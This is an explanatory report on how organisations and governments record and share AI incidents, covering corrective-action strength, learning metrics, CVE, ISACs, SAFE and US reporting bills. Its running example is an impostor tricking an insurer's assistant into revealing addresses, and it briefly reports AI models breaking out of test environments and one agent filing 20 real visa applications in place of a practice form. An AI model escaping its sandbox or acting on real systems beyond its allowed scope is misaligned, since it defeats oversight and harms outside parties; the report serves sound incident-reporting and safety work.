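|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Remove the hazard | The assistant has no access to addresses. A separate system posts the new card. |
| Strong | Block the error with software outside the model | The search tool opens only the signed-in customer's record. |
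| Medium | Catch the error early and limit the damage | Software pauses an account that asks about thirty policies in an hour. |
| Medium to weak | Change the model's training or instructions | A new line forbids the assistant to reveal addresses. |
| Weak | Add a rule or a second check for people | Two analysts must agree before closing a flag. |
| Weakest | Remind or retrain people | An email asks analysts to read flags promptly. |

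A model usually follows its instructions, but sometimes it doesn't. The insurer's new instruction, for example, still sometimes failed in other languages. Training can have a larger and more lasting effect, but nobody can be sure how far that effect carries over to a new situation.

Hospitals often choose weak actions. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) examined 227 investigations of serious events in the Australian state of Victoria. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 investigations carried out over eight years at an American institution. Training was the most common of the 731 proposed solutions, at 20%. Several kinds of event kept happening despite repeated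 investigations. This is what one would expect if the actions were weak, but the study had no comparison group, so it does not prove that weak actions were to blame.

Weak actions are attractive because a manager can send an email this afternoon, without a budget or anyone else's agreement, and mark the action complete. Redesigning the search tool takes engineers away from other work, and the investigator usually has no authority over them. So someone senior has to receive the recommendations and, if the company rejects a strong one, explain why in writing.

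Strong actions have drawbacks too. Switching off internet access for evaluations removes the danger to outsiders, but it makes the tests less like real use, and models are already good at recognising tests. If Anthropic never restored access, the company might first learn from its customers how a model behaves on live websites. This is presumably why the measure is temporary. In the long run, the protection will depend on better monitoring and training, which are lower in the table.

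### Measuring whether an organisation learns

Four measures cover most of what a board or regulator would want to know. All of them can mislead.

**Time to detection** runs from the start of a fault to the day the organisation recognises it. The three reviews give very different figures.

| Case | Start | First known warning | Recognised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | Testers, before release | 27 April | 3 days |
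| Claude's misdirected requests | 5 August 2025 | Users, in early August | Late August, when the investigation opened | About three weeks |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | None | 28 September | 72 days |

In the first two cases, people noticed something well before the organisation accepted that it had a problem, so better detection software alone would not have removed the delay. In the third, the organisation had no complaint to follow up because the only people who could have complained did not know about the problem.

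Averaging these delays can make a company look worse for searching harder. Suppose it finds four faults after 2, 3, 3 and 4 days, an average of 3. It then searches its old records and finds one that is 210 days old. The average rises to 44 days, although the company now knows more. It is better to report the median and list separately any cases found by searching old records.

**The share of actions completed** is the easiest figure to inflate, because a company can choose easy actions and call them finished when somebody closes the ticket. Suppose 18 of 20 actions (90%) are marked as done, and staff have checked 12 of those and found that 9 worked. The figure that matters is then 9 out of 20, or 45%. Counting weak actions, such as emails, separately from strong ones, such as redesigns, shows which kind is unfinished, and it will usually be the redesigns.

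**The recurrence rate** is how often a fault with the same cause comes back, divided by the amount of use. Regression tests measure it in advance for known inputs, and the log measures it in real use. When there are few cases, an apparent improvement may be chance. Suppose the assistant leaked six addresses in the 10 million conversations before a fix and two in the 10 million after it, a drop of two-thirds. If the fix had done nothing, each of the eight leaks would have been equally likely to fall before or after it, and two or fewer would have fallen after it about 14% of the time. The company should therefore keep watching before it claims success. It also has to define "the same cause" before it sees the results. If it defines the cause as a question about a replacement card, it will report no recurrence even if impostors are getting addresses by asking about letters.

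**Replies to the people who report** are worth measuring because people stop reporting when they get no reply. The useful figure is the share of them who were told, within a set time, what the organisation decided and why. An automatic receipt should not count. The measure should include outsiders, such as a customer who complained or an agency that received a false tip. An occasional survey can show whether they would report again.

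### When more reports are good news

A hospital ward with many reported errors may be more willing to report them than other wards. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-run teams to make the fewest. The units that nurses rated as better led had more recorded errors, and the rates differed about tenfold across the eight. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt able to talk about mistakes, while those under harsher managers hid them. With only eight units, the result was suggestive, but larger studies point the same way. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) found that staff at English hospitals with more reports tended to describe a better safety culture in a separate survey. The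 number of reports had no apparent connection with death rates.

A yearly audit of random cases is the best way to tell whether reports are rising because people are reporting more honestly or because the danger has grown, but some other signs take almost no effort to check.

Severe harm is harder to hide than a near miss, so its count depends less on people's willingness to report. Suppose the insurer's reports rise from 100 to 180 in a year while the number of conversations stays the same. If near misses went from 60 to 140 and cases of harm stayed at 40, staff are probably reporting more. If near misses went from 60 to 108 and cases of harm from 40 to 72, both have grown by 80%, and the insurer should assume the assistant has got worse until it finds another explanation.

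When reports rise, an organisation can also look at who is sending them and how soon after the mistake. Reports from departments that had never sent any before suggest growing trust, as does a shorter delay between a mistake and its report. A rise that comes entirely from one team in the week after a software update is more likely to reflect a fault.

Comparing companies by their number of reports is even harder, because they don't collect the same things. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, so a company with a thousand in its log may be the only one recording them. A target for the number of reports would make the figure unreliable even within one company. Staff who have to file five a month will report trivial problems such as typing errors to meet the target, leaving analysts less time for serious ones such as a leaked address.

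## Sharing incident reports beyond the organisation

After the insurer suspends his account, the impostor can sign up the same afternoon with a bank whose staff have never heard of him or his trick, and ask its assistant where a replacement card would be sent. Offenders also split one project between providers. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to improve the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The tool appeared to run on Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI could see the programming work but not the monitoring, and Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

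The same fault can also affect many products. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one AI system will probably work on others. A researcher who finds such an attack may therefore need to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms can take a day or more. Developers also repeat each other's testing mistakes. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments.

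Pooled records can reveal a pattern too faint for any one company to notice. Suppose 20 companies each get an average of one innocent request a month that looks like an attempt to extract an address, and then a new trick doubles the number of suspicious-looking requests. A company that sees two in a month has no reason for alarm, because chance would produce two or more in 26% of months. Together the companies see about 40 instead of 20, and chance would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 months. This works only if all 20 companies count the same thing, so disagreements about reporting systems are often about definitions.

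### Two models from cybersecurity

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has numbered publicly known software flaws since 1999. The nonprofit MITRE runs it with US government funding. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. A hospital that sees the number in a warning can look up which product has the flaw and whether a fix exists, and two researchers can tell that they have found the same flaw. Many software companies share the work by assigning numbers to flaws in their own products. The list's funding is insecure, and in April 2025 MITRE's government contract came within a day of lapsing.

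A number is most useful when a flaw has clear limits and a fix. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that companies can patch security flaws, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from a model. The replacement-card trick depended on one combination of model, instructions and search tool. An entry for it would have to describe that combination and give a failure rate, and both could change with the next update.

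Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass on news of threats within an industry, such as banking or health care. A member that suffers an attack sends in details such as the attacker's internet addresses, and the centre warns the others, usually without naming the victim. The US government proposed a centre for AI in July 2025. The following February, a senior official said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the IT industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* reported another plan, for a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information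 about vulnerabilities.

The largest developers already share information about risks privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement from March 2025 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have been trying out. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes. The forum, which these companies belong to, says that sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. An insurer or bank that deploys AI is not a member, so it benefits only if a developer acts on what it learns.

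### Reporting to learn and reporting to hold someone responsible

Wei and Heim use seven design choices to describe any reporting system. The table shows how each choice tends to vary with the system's aim.

| Choice | To learn | To hold someone accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent the next failure | Correct or punish the last one |
| Who sends and receives reports | Staff and companies report to a body that can't punish them | Companies and the public report to a regulator |
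| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Does not depend on the aim | Does not depend on the aim |
| How far the danger went | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory for companies |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Nobody, or only the body that receives the report | The regulator knows the company; members of the public may stay anonymous |
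| What follows a report | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and penalties |

Few reporting systems succeed both in helping organisations learn from mistakes and in holding companies accountable for them. Companies are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, but if the agency promises not to fine anyone, it can do little about a company that keeps making mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

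The insurer that leaked an address would report the incident differently to a learning system and to a regulator. For the learning system, it would describe the trick, the search tool's wide access and the flag that nobody read for 38 minutes, so that other insurers could check their own tools without needing to know its name. A regulator would want the insurer's name, the number of people affected and evidence of whether the insurer had neglected a legal duty.

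The nine American industries that Wei and Heim examined made these choices in very different ways:

| Industry | What Wei and Heim report |
|---|---|
| Aviation | The regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different jobs, alongside mandatory reports. |
| Nuclear power | Three international systems cover power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs a national system before it can join. |
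| Pesticides | Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres all contribute, and reports pass up through local, state and national bodies. |
| Pharmaceuticals | One system, MedWatch, has different forms for different people. By one estimate, device makers that must report by law supply 90% of its reports. |
| Cybersecurity | At least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies sometimes duplicate one another. |
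| Dams | One directory combines records from government, engineers and private collections. |
| Rail | The regulator copied aviation's confidential system, and NASA runs it, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. |
| Workplace safety | Specialists have proposed standard forms so that companies can compare reports. |
| Health care | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. |

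Several of these industries collect reports from more than one group because no single group sees every incident. A study of collisions between airliners and wildlife estimated that 91% reached the regulator's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%. AI failures are probably at least as scattered, since a hospital, a school and an insurer may all use the same model.

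There is some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, examined US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report a breach.

Companies also exploit unclear wording. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. When a US road safety agency was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that any defect existed. One of them later recalled cars for the faults the agency had identified.

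### Combining three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for CSET, concludes that no single kind of report is enough. It proposes mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and groups with no duty to report, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. If the insurer's assistant gave out hundreds of addresses, a law might require a report. Outsiders would learn about the wrong answer on flood cover that a clerk caught in time only if the insurer chose to report it. A customer whose claim the assistant wrongly rejected might be the only person to notice the error.

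Citizens need an obvious place to report incidents. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A government that relies on the public to report problems directly will therefore miss most of them, unless companies pass on serious complaints.

Dixon and Frase want one authority to set the minimum information that every report must contain, while each industry adds what it needs. They blame the lack of such a standard for the patchy and inconsistent records in American health care. They also want an independent board to investigate the most significant AI incidents, as the NTSB does for air crashes. They base their case on experience in health care, transport and cybersecurity, and nobody has yet tried the full combination for AI.

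### Where reports about AI go now

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit news reports. A similar collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. Dixon and Frase found that the two used different categories of harm, so researchers can't easily combine their data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a monitor since 2023 that searches the web for news of AI incidents and classifies them automatically.

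Incident databases built from news reports over-represent events that make a good story. Suppose there are 100 cases of fake celebrity videos and 1,000 cases of software wrongly cutting someone's benefits. If journalists cover half of the first kind and 1% of the second, the database will hold 50 fake videos and 10 benefit cuts, although the cuts were ten times as common. Famous companies also attract more coverage, and near misses known only inside a company attract none. News stories rarely include the technical details needed to explain a failure. These databases are good evidence that a type of harm occurs, but they can't be relied on to show how often.

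In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that different bodies could record the same facts. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the framework drew on his group's work and led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. A common form helps people compare existing reports, but it doesn't provide information about incidents that nobody reported.

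Company threat reports, such as OpenAI's account of the monitoring tool, contain details that journalists can't get. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and involved the authorities. Security specialists complained that the report lacked technical details, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would have helped others check their own systems. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they can't report misuse they failed to detect.

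Reports required by law go to public authorities. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. New York's will go to a new office in its financial regulator. Since 2023, China has required AI services to report illegal content. These authorities can demand facts that a news database will never have, though mostly about serious events.

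The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Systems proposed or launched in 2026

The most detailed new proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for security incidents involving AI agents. It began with the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, wrote the draft, and Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face are among its authors. FLARE-AI, the flaw-reporting software from Longpre's group, opened earlier, on 1 July.

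Congress has two bills on AI incident reporting. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). H.R. 9477 would make reports compulsory, according to PYMNTS and PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

| System | Who runs it | Who reports | Protection for those who report | What others learn | Stage |
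|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | A working group, with a promise of independent governance | Members, including developers, deployers, cloud companies and researchers | Confidential reports, but no legal immunity | Factual reports where appropriate, plus general advice, tests and detection rules | Draft open for comment |
| FLARE-AI | Longpre's research group, with open-source software | Anyone | The person chooses who receives the report | Depends on the recipients | Working demonstration that delivers to a few organisations |
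| H.R. 9333 | NIST, or a university or research institution it chooses | Anyone, voluntarily | None against lawsuits | A national database of flaws, with rules on publication still to come | Bill |
| H.R. 9477 | US Department of Commerce | Designated developers of powerful models, within seven days | The department keeps reports from the public but can use them to enforce the law | Congress hears of the most serious threats within 48 hours | Bill |

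Under H.R. 9333, a flaw need not have caused harm or involved bad intent, so the database could include near misses and failing prompts. H.R. 9477 provides much clearer accountability, because a developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

The White House is also designing a federal process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) connects it with Anthropic's disclosures in October. One of the company's models, unable to load a practice copy of a visa form, had found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon after put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way to do so.

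### Would SAFE work?

SAFE's members would report when an agent breaks into someone else's system, leaks confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) explains that a company couldn't justify failing to report an incident by saying it had believed the target was a simulation. The break-ins by Anthropic's model would therefore have been reportable, although the model's instructions described the test as a simulation.

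Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and report to the exchange within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90. Members would also keep prompts, records of the agent's tool calls, and its permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software that surrounds an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

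The comparison with aviation is weaker on trust. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls reporting his own mistake to NASA after clipping restricted airspace. He trusted NASA because it was a public body that could neither punish him nor profit from his report. SAFE has no equivalent, and governments would take part only as observers. Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. Any exception to publication would be narrow and temporary, and the company involved could not decide on it alone.

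A reader replied that SAFE would depend on what AI companies chose to send. Pilots report partly because they gain limited immunity, and controllers can see aircraft on radar whether or not anyone reports, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents in the same way. Accascina conceded this but said a common record would still be better than none.

SAFE also depends on which organisations join. The alliance had more than 120 members in August, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused that summer's best-known break-ins, were not among them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

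### Why companies hold back

McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle to sharing, because plaintiffs may be able to use a company's own incident records to prove harm. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. The usual remedy is to keep reports out of court or limit liability for those who share them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain their reports, though they might not act as they predicted.

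Legal protection hasn't always been enough to get organisations to share reports. A US law from 2015 shields companies that share certain information about cyber threats, yet a government audit found that the number of items shared through the official automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a large contributor had stopped sending them. Railway companies mostly stayed out of their confidential scheme, and some of those that joined left because they thought it was ineffective. People need to see some benefit from reporting as well as protection from punishment.

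The 2015 legal shield is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In November, the White House task force discussed how companies in banking, energy and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it had adopted no new protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for such discussions also lacks the liability protection its predecessor had.

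Competition also discourages companies from sharing incident reports, because a company that admits its failures can look worse than a rival that hides them. A law that makes every company report removes much of this disadvantage, and the breach laws suggest that such duties can change behaviour if they are tightly worded. A voluntary exchange can instead remove names from the reports. Rivals may also worry that sharing information could break competition law, so the Frontier Model Forum set up legal safeguards before its members began sharing. The members do share information, which is some evidence that the safeguards work, but outsiders can't tell how much they share or what they leave out.

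A report may also reveal trade secrets or customers' private data. Exchanges deal with this by asking for less information, restricting how recipients use it and removing identifying details. Aviation shows that an organisation can keep confidential reports safe for decades. Aviation reports are often useful without an airline's secrets, but Wei and Heim warn that learning from an AI failure may require details of the model and its training data that developers are reluctant to share.

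Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, so security researchers usually tell the maker first and wait for a fix. The evidence supports some delay but not permanent secrecy. The economist Ashish Arora and his colleagues found that software makers released patches sooner when a flaw was public, and that attacks rose when a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw. An AI developer may have no complete fix to wait for, so it may have to warn other companies of the general pattern without one.

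### What McGregor advises

McGregor wrote his advice in June 2026, after eight years of work on the database. He had hoped that companies and governments would build linked collections of their own, but they mostly have not.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't increase the company's liability. At the insurer, one requirement might be that the search tool open only the signed-in customer's record. Engineers can act on that, and a plaintiff would gain little from it. But another insurer that saw only the rule would learn nothing about the trick or the unread flag. Lawyers in this role might also tell investigators to write less down, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found some did after cyberattacks. McGregor accepts that the arrangement needs careful design and is working on it with Arcadia Impact,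 a nonprofit.

He advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label them clearly as such. Officials already know how to handle security data from systems such as CVE, and companies resist less because, unlike records of harm, these records don't risk increasing their liability. Governments could add other kinds of harm once they had the staff and experience. He likes H.R. 9333 because it starts with definitions and voluntary reports.

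His advice is probably the quickest way to get a working government system, but it would delay coverage of some of the cases where people most need one. A database of security incidents might include the case of the man who tricked the insurer's assistant, but it would omit that of the people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care, because nobody had attacked the algorithm.
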